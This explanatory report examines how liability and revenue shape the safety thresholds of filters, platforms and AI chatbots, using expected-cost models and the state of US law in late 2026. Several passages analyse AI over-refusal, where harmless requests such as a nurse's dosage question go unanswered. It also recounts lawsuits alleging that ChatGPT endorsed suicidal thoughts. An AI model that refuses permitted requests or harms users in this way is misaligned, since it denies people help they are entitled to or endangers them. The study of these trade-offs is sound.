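# How the costs firms bear from AI harms and from over-blocking shape safety thresholds

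## Safety thresholds, the two kinds of error and who pays for each

Companies that run social networks, app stores and AI chatbots use software to estimate how likely a post, advert or question is to do harm, and block it if the estimate is high enough. A system's safety threshold is the level of estimated risk at which it blocks, refuses, bans or reports. In practice, every threshold produces two kinds of error. Over-blocking (a false positive) means blocking something harmless, as when a nurse asks a chatbot about lethal doses and gets no answer. When an AI model over-blocks by declining to answer, this is usually called over-refusal. Under-blocking (a false negative) means letting something harmful through.

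The firm that sets the threshold bears only part of the cost of either error. The victim of a scam advert loses money whether or not the platform compensates anyone, and a nurse whose legitimate question is blocked loses time that appears in no company's accounts. A firm that bears a larger share of the cost of one error than of the other has a reason to set a threshold that is stricter (excess caution) or looser (excess laxity) than the one that would minimise total cost to everyone. Whether firms predictably err towards caution or laxity depends on who bears which costs, and may differ between a scam advert, a question about viruses and a conversation about suicide.

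### How a request becomes a decision

A classifier is an automated system that scores a request, answer, post or account for likely harm. Developers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it then gives each new item a number, typically between 0 and 1. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, describe how commercial filters use that number. The software computes a risk score for an answer, passes the answer if the score is at or below a fixed cutoff, and otherwise returns nothing. They put OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails in this class. (They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing filter.)

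A score cutoff is the easiest threshold to see, because someone at the firm can read it and change it. A trained refusal is harder to see, because the developer rewards the model for declining some requests and answering others, and the resulting tendency to decline isn't written down as a number. Outsiders can estimate it only by sending the model many requests and counting the refusals. In some systems, a second language model judges each answer under written instructions, and the wording of those instructions sets the threshold.

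A rule for banning accounts usually draws on a longer record, such as a user's flagged requests over several weeks, though one grave request may be enough. Courts occasionally intervene in these decisions. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing in May, after an ex-girlfriend alleged that he had used the chatbot to harass her. A firm whose systems detect signs of planned violence also needs a rule for when to tell the police.

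### The expected-cost rule

The costs of the two errors determine where the threshold should lie. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle that a decision-maker should estimate the probability of each possibility, then take the action with the lowest expected cost. These costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money.

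Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of blocking something harmless, and C_FN the cost of allowing something harmful. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper action when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

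p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If blocking a harmless request costs $1 and allowing a harmful one costs $99, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

Suppose blocking a harmless request costs $1 and allowing a harmful one costs $99. Of 100 requests that each have exactly a 1% chance of being harmful, on average 99 are harmless and one is not. Blocking them all costs 99 × $1 and allowing them all costs 1 × $99. These are equal, so the threshold is 1%. A correctly set filter therefore blocks borderline requests even though 99 in 100 of them are harmless. At a 5% chance of harm, 95 in 100 are still harmless, but blocking all 100 costs $95 and allowing them costs $495. Finding that nearly all the requests a firm refused were harmless therefore doesn't show that the firm is too cautious without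 some estimate of the two costs.

Elkan's illustration is a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it stops a fraud and loses it $20 if it annoys a legitimate customer. On those figures the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. The figures cover only the bank's gains and losses, and leave out those of a traveller stranded abroad, who may lose far more than $20 from a declined card. The formula gives the best threshold for whoever's costs go into it, so a firm that enters only its own shares of the two costs will generally get a different threshold from a planner who enters everyone's.

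C_FN is the harm that blocking would have prevented, so it may be small, even for an alarming subject, if the same instructions are on the first page of a web search. The cost of a false positive depends on what the firm does with the flag. A harmless user loses one answer if the firm refuses and the whole service if it bans them, and a police report can do much more harm. If wrongly reporting someone does $1,000 of damage and a missed harm still costs $99, the threshold for reporting is 1,000 / 1,099, or about 91%, which is consistent with a threshold of 1% for refusing.

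The rule also assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 5 in every 100 items scored 0.05 really are harmful. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a developer with a calibrated model and enough representative data can set the threshold directly from the costs. Elkan warned that one common family of classifiers ranks items in roughly the right order but gives estimates too close to 0 or 1. A developer using one of these classifiers has to find a threshold by testing.

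### Rare harms and false alarms

Most requests to a general chatbot are harmless, and this alone means that many of the requests a filter blocks are harmless too. For example, a filter might block 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones on a service with a million requests a day and the same $1 and $99 costs. How much it achieves depends on the base rate, the proportion of all requests that are harmful.

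| | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 19,998 |
| Harmless share of everything blocked | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Total cost with the filter | $24,930 | $20,493 |
| Total cost without it | $99,000 | $9,900 |

The filter cuts total cost by about three quarters at the higher base rate but doubles it at the lower one. Users would hardly notice the difference, since almost everything blocked is harmless in both cases. The 2% is the false positive rate, which Kuamr and colleagues define as the chance that the filter rejects a safe item. This differs from the share of blocked items that are harmless, and a firm that publishes one without the base rate has not disclosed the other.

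Scores can also overstate the probability of harm because developers often train classifiers on sets with a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic contains. They do this because harmful examples are scarce and useful. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the resulting probabilities. In its simplest form, the formula multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds. A classifier trained on a set that was half harmful might give a request a score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one. In traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.9%, just below the 1% threshold. The correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in training and in real traffic, which is false when attackers reword their requests to get past a filter.

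### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

A firm can cut its refusals in two ways. It can raise the score at which it blocks requests, which lets more harmful requests through along with the harmless ones. Or it can build a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which can reduce both kinds of error.

Engineers use an ROC plot to show the difference between moving a filter's cutoff and improving its classifier. In the form that *Cost Curves* (2006) describes, the horizontal axis gives the proportion of negative (here harmless) items that the classifier gets wrong, and the vertical axis gives the proportion of positive (harmful) items that it gets right. Each cutoff is one point, and moving the cutoff traces a curve from the corner where the filter blocks nothing to the corner where it blocks everything. A better classifier has a curve closer to the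 top left. So if a firm reports that refusals fell by half, readers can't tell whether the classifier improved or the cutoff became more lenient unless the firm also reports what proportion of harmful requests the filter blocked before and after.

Kumar and colleagues propose a "no-free-lunch" hypothesis that any attempt to minimise the harm that gets through must reduce usefulness or convenience. This is true of a single classifier with a movable cutoff, because moving the cutoff to catch more harmful content also blocks more harmless content. The hypothesis seems too strong as a claim about successive classifiers, since a new one can make fewer errors of both kinds than an old one.

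Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, proved that if a model can produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases meets that condition. Idealised policies about whether a statement is true, or what code will do when run, do not, and any filter that blocks everything they forbid also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. This does not imply a minimum average error rate, so a filter may still be very accurate in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes such a policy has to choose which errors to accept and should state the tolerated rate openly.

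### Who bears the cost

Under-blocking first harms the victims, who can lose money, their health or sometimes their lives. They may be the firm's own users or third parties who never used the product. The firm then bears part of the cost, because courts can award damages, regulators can impose fines, and press coverage can drive away customers, advertisers and recruits. How much it bears depends partly on who the victim is. A platform can lose the custom of a user robbed through a scam advert, but not that of someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video on a site they never visit. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point to economic models in which a platform has no financial incentive to avoid harming such outsiders.

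The losses from over-blocking are more scattered. Users lose an answer, an audience or an account. Other people lose out without knowing it, such as readers who would have seen a removed post or patients whose doctor could not get a reply. Amer and colleagues add that a blocked output may have contained a warning or a remedy, so over-blocking can cause physical harm. The firm loses business only from users who notice the refusal, mind it and can switch to another service.

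### Who can sue whom in late 2026

In the United States a victim's chances in court depend heavily on whether another user or the firm's own system produced the harmful material.

| Who has lost something | Usual claim against the firm | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of another user's post, advert or app | Liability for the content, or for the platform's design | Section 230 bars many content claims; some design claims proceed |
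| User harmed by a chatbot's answers | Negligence, product liability, failure to warn | Suits pending, some settled |
| Third party attacked by a chatbot's user | Negligence, failure to warn | The existence of a duty is in dispute |
| The public, through a state attorney general | Deceptive safety claims, misuse of children's data | Suits pending |
| User wrongly refused or banned | Breach of contract | Few prospects |
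| People who never saw the blocked material | None in practice | No route to court |

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, shields companies from liability over the comments, adverts, pictures and videos on their platforms. It still stops lawsuits. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss a proposed class action over cryptocurrency scam apps in Google's app store, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. Claims about a platform's own design have had more success. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that a California judge tentatively ruled in February that TikTok must face the state's allegations of addictive features. Meta and Google have lost a verdict in Los Angeles over a young woman's mental health,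 and Meta asked the judge in June to overturn it under Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

Platforms pay to defend even the lawsuits they win, and a federal appeals court raised that cost in August 2026. The Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection, so it may have to fight the whole case first. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) predicts that services will take down more user speech in response. Cope opposes the ruling, and the prediction is so far untested.

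A chatbot's answer comes from the firm's own model, so it is unclear whether Section 230 covers it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that only ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers, which means a plaintiff must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Product liability, some of which requires no proof of fault, depends on whether the law treats software as a product or a service, and no state court has clearly settled that. Negligence covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so on Ramakrishnan's reading a company whose carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer may owe nothing. Legislatures have begun to make limited changes. California has barred defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

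The leading ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using the Character.AI chatbot app. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was protected speech (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four others in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view.

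OpenAI faces the largest group of claims. In February a San Francisco court combined twelve suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service". Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety. Counting Florida's suit from June, nine state courts now have similar claims before them (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). As of 1 December, families were still arguing in San Francisco over whether the company is legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

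Victims who were not part of the chatbot conversation face a further obstacle. After the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts agree, a firm that decides not to call the police will seldom have to pay damages for that decision.

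Wrongly blocked users have much weaker legal options than people who are harmed. Firms commonly reserve the right to refuse or suspend service in their terms, a separate clause of Section 230 protects good-faith removal of material that the firm considers objectionable, and platforms can claim a free-speech right to choose what they carry. European law gives users of online platforms a right to appeal, but an American who loses an afternoon to a mistaken refusal has suffered too small a loss to interest a lawyer. People also cannot complain about a blocked answer or post if they never learn that it existed.

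## Why liability can make a firm block too much

A firm has a reason to block more than would be best for everyone when victims can sue it for the harm it lets through but users cannot sue it for blocking harmless requests. Whether it does block too much also depends on what else it loses from each error, such as customers and revenue. A small change to the expected-cost rule lets us compare the incentives to block and to allow.

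### The two-share model

Let B be the value that everyone together gets from a harmless item, and H the damage that a harmful one does. The item could be a post, an advert or an AI answer. A planner who counted everyone's costs would block an item once its probability of harm passed B / (B + H). A firm counts only what it pays itself. Suppose it bears a share b of the value lost when it blocks something harmless, and a share h of the damage when it lets something harmful through. If p is the probability of harm, blocking costs the firm (1 − p) × bB on average and allowing costs it p × hH. It therefore blocks when

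p > bB / (bB + hH).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the right-hand side by b gives B / (B + (h/b)H), which is the planner's formula with the damage multiplied by h/b. If a firm bears half the harm and a tenth of the lost value, h/b is 5, so the firm treats $99 of damage as if it were $495.

If h is greater than b, the threshold is too low, so the firm blocks too much. If b is greater than h, the threshold is too high, so the firm blocks too little. If the two shares are equal, the threshold is right, even if both are tiny. The table gives thresholds for harmless items worth $1 each.

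| | Damage of $9 | Damage of $99 | Damage of $9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Firm with h = 0.5 and b = 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Firm with h = 0.05 and b = 0.5 | 53% | 9% | 0.1% |

Greater damage lowers all three thresholds but never changes which firm is too cautious and which is too lax. A firm that blocks nearly everything near a catastrophic subject may be doing what a planner would do. Severity can still matter indirectly by changing the shares of the costs that firms bear, because a death may lead to lawsuits and press coverage that a small loss does not.

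If 1,000 requests each have a 0.5% chance of causing $99 of damage, on average 995 are harmless and five are not. Blocking them all destroys $995 of value and allowing them causes $495 of damage, so a planner would allow them. The firm in the second row would lose $99.50 by blocking them and $247.50 by allowing them, so it blocks them. At a 5% chance of harm, a planner would block the requests, but the firm in the third row would lose $475 by blocking all 1,000 and $247.50 by allowing them, so it allows them.

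The formula assumes that the firm knows both costs, that its probability estimates are accurate, and that it can only block or allow. In practice, a firm that cannot predict how courts will rule has to guess h. A firm whose classifier overestimates risk will block too much even if its two shares are equal. Many firms can also pay someone to look more closely before they decide. Both shares also vary by subject, so the same firm can be too cautious about one subject and too lax about another.

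### Hosts that pay for harm and earn nothing from speech

The idea that unequal shares distort a firm's choices predates today's AI companies. Around 2000, American courts were deciding whether internet companies should pay when their users infringed copyright. The standard economic advice was strict liability, under which defendants pay for the harm even if they weren't careless. For example, a factory that pays for every injury it causes will take exactly the precautions worth their cost.

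Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, objected that this advice assumes the defendant also captures the full benefit of its activity, which an internet provider doesn't. For example, Yale University supplied the connection its students used to swap music on Napster, a file-sharing service, but the students got most of the benefit. When the band Metallica sued Yale in April 2000, the university promptly blocked Napster.

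Hamdani's main example is a website full of photographs. Each photograph is worth $200 to the site's owner, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringement does $1,000 of harm, for which whoever hosts the site is liable. Two filters are available, each costing $20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no legal ones. Filter B catches 60% but also removes a tenth of the legal ones. The table compares an owner who hosts the site on her own computer with a hosting company that charges her a flat fee.

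| | Owner's net gain per photograph | Hosting company's cost per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $100 | $100 |
| Filter A | $120 | $70 |
| Filter B | $110 | $60 |

The owner picks A, which is also best for society. The hosting company picks B because it pays for infringements and loses nothing when a legal photograph is removed. In the two-share model, its b is zero, so its threshold is also zero and it would block anything that carried any risk.

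Smaller penalties do not solve this. On these figures, the company would use no filter if the penalty were below about $333 and Filter B if it were higher, so no penalty would make it choose A. Hamdani argues that smaller penalties can work when the company loses something with each item it removes, like an auction site that takes a percentage of every sale. If the hosting company received 10% of the site's revenue, or $20 per photograph, a penalty of up to $200 would make it prefer A to B.

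However, on the same figures, the company would do better still with no filter. It would then break even, earning $20 per photograph and paying $20 in expected penalties. With Filter A it would earn $19, pay $10 in expected penalties and $20 for the filter, and lose $11. The company pays the full price of the filter but gets only part of the benefit. So bringing the two shares closer together can correct a firm's preference between strict and lenient filters but still leave it unwilling to pay for an accurate one.

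In principle the customer could pay the company to be less strict. Moving from Filter B to Filter A is worth $20 per photograph to the customer and costs the company only $10, so both could gain from a deal. Hamdani gives several reasons why such deals are rare. Customers can't easily see which policy a provider follows. Microsoft's Hotmail service, for example, blocked some outgoing messages for months before users learned that this was deliberate. A company that promises to screen lightly also creates a document that future plaintiffs could use against it. And users tend to choose a provider for its speed and price, or have no choice, as when a university provides a student's internet access. Since these obstacles are greater for some services than for others, Hamdani concludes that no single liability rule suits them all.

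### Collateral censorship

Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when an intermediary removes lawful speech because it fears liability for someone else's words. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, asks why the law should protect an intermediary more than the original speaker. Wu finds it insufficient to give the familiar answer that speech benefits many people who never pay for it, because this is equally true of the original speaker's words, and the law does hold that speaker liable.

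Wu argues that an intermediary gains even less from a given statement than the speaker does, and runs a greater risk. People post reviews and accusations to build a reputation, take revenge, warn others or express themselves. A website gets none of these benefits. Any advertising money it earns depends on the total amount of content and hardly changes when one post disappears. The speaker is also better informed. An employee who accuses a company of fraud knows what she saw, while a message board has many posts to assess, little time, and no way to check her story.

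A message board that is liable for defamation will delete posts that their authors would have risked publishing. The deletions will include some of the most valuable posts, because a true report of corporate wrongdoing is as likely to bring a lawsuit as a false one. In the two-share model, the author has a fairly high b and the message board has a very low one. If the law gives both the same h, the message board will be much more cautious than the author.

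### A platform that can remove, keep or investigate

Grimmelmann and Zhang's *An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2023) turns these arguments into a formal model. Users send posts to a platform, which knows only the probability that each one is harmful. The platform can remove a post, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain whether it is harmful. Every post left up brings the platform some revenue and society some benefit, but a harmful one also injures a third party. The model assumes that each post's benefit to society exceeds the revenue it brings the platform. It orders posts from worthwhile to worthless, with revenue and benefit falling as the probability of harm rises.

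To compare legal rules, suppose each post earns the platform 10 cents, is worth $1 to society as a whole, and does $100 of harm if it is harmful. Even a harmful post is worth $1 to someone, so its net damage is $99, and the planner's threshold is again 1%. If nobody can investigate, the platform does the following under each rule.

| Rule | What the platform removes | Compared with the planner |
|---|---|---|
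| Blanket immunity | Nothing | Too lax |
| Strict liability | Posts above 0.1% | Too cautious |
| Negligence, with the standard set at 1% | Posts above 1% | The same |
| Liability on notice, if victims complain about everything | Posts above 0.1% | Too cautious |
| Strict liability with a subsidy of 90 cents per post | Posts above 1% | The same |
| Must-carry | Nothing | Too lax |

Under **blanket immunity**, which is roughly what Section 230 provides, the platform never pays for harm and removes only what loses it money. The table shows this rule as too lax because every post in the example is profitable. Immunity can also lead a platform to remove too much. If advertisers avoid videos of a war, a platform may lose money on footage that the public ought to see, and remove it without any legal threat. Grimmelmann and Zhang think immunity is easiest to justify when posts have large benefits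 for outsiders, when harm is hard to detect, and when the harmful material is unprofitable anyway.

Under strict liability, a platform pays for all the harm caused by the posts it hosts. If a post has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, earns the platform 10 cents, and exposes it to 50 cents in expected damages, the platform will remove it. Yet keeping the post would have brought society $1 in benefits at an expected cost of 50 cents. Grimmelmann and Zhang prove that strict liability always causes over-removal under their assumptions. The proof depends on assuming both that the platform can't tell which posts are harmful and that it captures only part of the posts' value.

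Suppose a review costs 20 cents and establishes whether a post is harmful. Society gains from a review when the probability of harm is between about 0.2% and 80%. Below that range, a review costs more than the harm it would prevent, and above it, too few posts would prove harmless to justify the expense. A strictly liable platform would review nothing, because it would be spending 20 cents to save a post that earns it 10 cents. It would instead delete every post with a probability of harm above 0.1%. If reviews cost 5 cents, the platform would review posts from about 0.05% to 50%, but society would gain from reviewing posts up to 95%. Cheaper review therefore reduces over-removal without ending it. If review were free, the platform would have no reason to delete a profitable harmless post, though it might still delete harmless posts that lost it money.

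A negligence rule makes the platform liable only for posts above a level of risk that a court considers unreasonable, so the platform has no reason to review or delete posts below that level. Grimmelmann and Zhang would set this standard at the point where society wants investigation to begin. Above the standard, the platform still reviews too little and deletes too much. When review costs more than a post earns, as in the 20-cent case, the platform will delete everything above the standard wherever the court puts it. The court would then do better to set the standard at 1%, which is the right cutoff if no one will review anything. To set any such standard, the court must know the value of the posts, the harm they do, the probability of that harm and the cost of review. A standard set too low works like strict liability, and one set too high works like immunity.

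Under **liability on notice**, a platform becomes liable for a post once a victim has complained about it. The victim is often better placed to investigate. If checking a post costs the victim $5 and the potential harm is $100, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 5%. If victims complained only after checking, platforms would remove the harmful posts and leave the rest. But victims can also complain without checking. When everyone does so, the platform learns nothing from a complaint but still becomes liable, so it behaves as it would under strict liability.

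The remedy is to make complaints more informative, either by requiring evidence or by penalising false ones. American copyright law penalises people who knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing. According to Grimmelmann and Zhang, courts have made this penalty almost ineffective by excusing anyone who sincerely believed the material was infringing, however unreasonable that belief was. Grimmelmann and Zhang prefer the approach of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives priority to complaints from approved "trusted flaggers" who have a duty to be accurate.

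A subsidy directly raises b, the platform's revenue from each post. In the example, paying the platform 90 cents for each post it carries would raise that revenue to $1, the post's full value to society. A strictly liable platform would then make the same decisions as the planner, including about which posts to review. But the government would have to know what each kind of post was worth to society and to the platform, and it would pay 90 cents each for millions of posts that the platform would have carried anyway. Paying only for posts at risk of removal would be cheaper but would require even more information.

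A must-carry rule forces the platform to host everything. This helps only if the good posts it keeps up outweigh the bad ones, and if the platform can survive the losses on material it would rather not host. Legislators often limit the duty to lawful content, which allows the platform to remove a post after finding that it is harmful. Investigating costs money, so the platform will investigate only posts that are expensive enough to host, and it will leave up harmful posts that are profitable.

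Grimmelmann and Zhang also describe how liability could discourage platforms from moderating until Section 230 removed the problem. In 1995 a New York court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that an online service which edited its message boards was responsible for what remained on them. An earlier decision had cleared a service that did no editing. Under these two decisions, a platform that moderated was liable for whatever it missed, but it could avoid that liability by not moderating. Stopping could well be more profitable, so punishing imperfect moderation could lead platforms to stop moderating altogether. The legal scholar Eric Goldman calls this the moderator's dilemma.

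Grimmelmann and Zhang acknowledge that their model has limits. They assume that courts always discover the truth eventually, which real courts do not, and that riskier posts are less valuable. But a scandalous accusation against a politician is more likely to be false than ordinary news and more important if true. When value rises with risk, a single risk cutoff may no longer be the best policy, and a platform might do better to allow some high-risk posts while removing less risky ones of little value.

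### Does the argument apply to AI companies?

Hamdani, Wu, and Grimmelmann and Zhang all write about firms that carry other people's speech. An AI company's own model generates the answer, and the company often charges the reader. Both differences could change the shares of the costs of harm and over-blocking that the company bears.

The model writes the answer itself, which weakens the company's claim to Section 230 protection and should raise h, though by how much is still unclear. Hamdani points out that firms tend to take more care than necessary, to be safe, when they don't know what level of care courts will demand. The main lawsuits against AI companies are still undecided, which is a reason to expect some excess caution on the subjects of those suits, such as suicide. This reason is weaker where companies expect to win, as they may in suits over a user's attack on a stranger.

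The worry about collateral censorship remains even when a company's model composes the words, because the company is only partly a speaker by Wu's test. Wu argues that immunity should not protect a firm in the position of an original speaker, but the test is whether the firm has a speaker's incentives, and Wu criticises courts for asking instead who made up the content. A blogger who repeats a rumour is a speaker even though someone else invented it. An AI company has no grudge or conviction behind any particular answer, and no first-hand knowledge of whether an accusation in it is true. But it sells the answer, and its reputation depends on the quality of its answers, so it falls somewhere between a message board and a newspaper. Hamdani suggests that strict liability causes less excess caution at newspapers because the publisher, rather than the reporter, receives most of the profit from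 a story.

Wu makes a second exception for liability based on the firm's own conduct, such as breaking a promise to scan a customer's email for viruses. The state suits over AI companies' safety claims resemble this case. A company can avoid such liability by making more modest claims, without refusing more questions.

How much the company loses by refusing depends on how it charges. If it charges a flat monthly subscription, it is in much the same position as Hamdani's hosting company. A refusal loses it no revenue that month and saves the cost of computing an answer, so it loses money only if the user cancels. Suppose a mistaken refusal costs a user $1 and raises the chance that she leaves by 0.1 percentage points, and the company would have earned $200 in future profit by keeping her. The refusal then costs the company 20 cents on average, so b is 0.2, and the company will be too cautious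 if it expects to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. A company that charges by the amount of text also loses the profit on the blocked answer, but this may be only a cent or two, so b still depends mainly on whether users leave.

A chatbot may have a higher b than a platform deciding about a single post, because a person who asks a question knows at once that the chatbot has refused it, whereas most people who would have read a deleted post never learn that it existed. More of an answer's value also goes to the person who asked, who might pay for it. Grimmelmann and Zhang think strict liability suits factories better than platforms because a factory captures nearly all the value of the goods it makes. A private answer about a tax form is closer to a factory's product than a viral video is. But an answer that helps a researcher develop a vaccine can benefit millions of people who pay the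 AI company nothing.

AI companies also have more alternatives to blocking than Grimmelmann and Zhang's platform does. A chatbot can ask what the information is for, answer part of a question, or leave out the dangerous step. A company can also fall back to a less capable model for a flagged request instead of refusing it. These options reduce the value lost when a harmless request triggers the filter, so a low threshold does less damage. They don't fully replace an investigation, because a chatbot usually can't check whether a user who claims to be a nurse is one.

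The assumption that risky material is less valuable looks especially doubtful for AI. A detailed answer about how a virus spreads between cells may be more dangerous than a general one and also more useful to a legitimate laboratory. The planner's threshold for a question depends on the B and H of that question, so one cutoff for everything related to viruses will probably be wrong for many of the people who ask. A company that can verify a customer's identity and purpose could set a separate threshold for laboratories.

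Finally, liability that depends on what a company knows could discourage AI companies from looking for harm. If a company is required to act only on dangers it knows about, it can limit its liability by examining fewer conversations. Hamdani made this criticism of knowledge-based rules for internet providers and recommended combining them with a legal duty to monitor. Without such a duty, a company could refuse too many questions that are openly about a dangerous subject while missing dangerous users whose individual questions look harmless.

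## Why firms can block too little: unpaid harms, harmful revenue and competition

A firm blocks too little when its share of the harm, h, is smaller than its share of the lost value, b. Many victims recover nothing from the firm, which keeps h low. Harmful items can also earn the firm money, which makes it too lenient even if h and b are equal.

### Why the firm's share of harm is often small

Suppose one victim in five traces the harm to the firm, half of those sue, and half of those who sue recover their full loss. The firm then pays 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of the harm.

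Legal immunity means that people who sue platforms rarely recover anything. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) describes an advertiser who tricked Google users into buying phone services they didn't want. A federal court dismissed the users' suit against Google in 2009 under Section 230. Courts have ruled both ways on online shops. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon was not legally the seller of other merchants' goods, but a California court held it strictly liable in 2021 for a defective hoverboard that a foreign merchant had shipped directly to the customer.

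Other victims never sue. A scam that takes $40 from each of 100,000 people does $4 million of damage, but no victim has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer alone. Someone who falls for a forged video may never learn which company's software made it.

Lost business also counts towards h, but bystanders are not customers and have no business to withdraw. Spier and Van Loo consider the economic case for liability strongest when the victims are bystanders. For example, people killed in a terrorist attack organised on social media could not have protected themselves by staying off the platform.

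In principle, courts could make up for the victims who never sue by awarding extra damages to those who do. If one victim in five recovers, awarding five times the loss would make the firm pay for the whole harm on average. But extra damages don't help if the firm has no money left to pay them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who escape detection from injurers who cannot pay, whom earlier writers had treated as one group.

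### Damages larger than the firm's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a person or firm judgment proof if it cannot fully pay the damages it legally owes. A judgment-proof firm takes too little care because it cannot lose more than its assets. A firm with $1 billion in assets has the same reason to prevent $100 billion of damage as to prevent $1 billion, so its h for the larger harm is at most 1%.

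This changes the effect of severity in the two-share model. Once the damage exceeds the firm's assets, h falls as the damage grows, so greater damage can turn a cautious firm into a lax one, which never happens when h is fixed. Suppose a firm with $1 billion pays in full for any harm it can afford, and bears half the value lost through over-blocking. It is too cautious about harms below $2 billion, because h is greater than 0.5, so it would refuse too many questions about ordinary injuries. At $2 billion its two shares are equal and its threshold is right. At $100 billion its threshold is about 50 times too high, so it would refuse too few questions about catastrophes.

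The largest technology companies can pay for most of the harms that people now sue over, so the problem of firms being unable to pay for the harm they cause matters more for small firms and for extreme risks. But a large company can also limit what it would have to pay by placing a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

A government could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they can't, it weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for accidents but can't charge careless firms more. Either requirement may also keep small firms with worthwhile products out of the market.

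MacMinn (2002) notes in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that strict liability and negligence give judgment-proof parties different incentives. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so even a firm with modest assets may find that care worth its cost.

### Revenue from harmful items

Let r be the revenue that a firm earns from each harmful item. If p is the probability of harm, allowing an item costs the firm p × (hH − r) on average, because the revenue offsets part of what it pays for the harm. Blocking still costs it (1 − p) × bB, which already includes the revenue from harmless items. The firm therefore blocks when

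p > bB / (bB + hH − r).

The planner's threshold stays the same, because the revenue only moves money from one party to another. The table gives the firm's thresholds when a harmless item is worth $1, a harmful one does $99 of damage, and the firm bears half the lost value. With these values, the planner's threshold is 1%.

| Revenue per harmful item | Firm that pays 5% of the harm | Firm that pays 50% of the harm |
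|---|---|---|
| $0 | 9% | 1.0% |
| $1 | 11% | 1.0% |
| $3 | 20% | 1.1% |
| $4 | 34% | 1.1% |
| $4.95 | Never blocks | 1.1% |

Revenue from harmful items matters most when h is already low. A firm that pays 5% of the harm expects to lose $4.95 on each harmful item, so $3 of revenue more than halves its loss. For a firm that expects to lose $49.50, the same $3 cuts the loss by only about 6%.

Suppose the firm in the middle column has 1,000 adverts that each have a 15% chance of being harmful. Blocking them all would cost it 850 × $0.50, or $425. If harmful adverts brought in no revenue, allowing them all would cost it 150 × $4.95, or $742.50, so it would block them. If each harmful advert brings in $3, allowing them all costs it 150 × ($4.95 − $3), or $292.50, so it runs them. The public then suffers $14,850 of damage in exchange for $850 of value.

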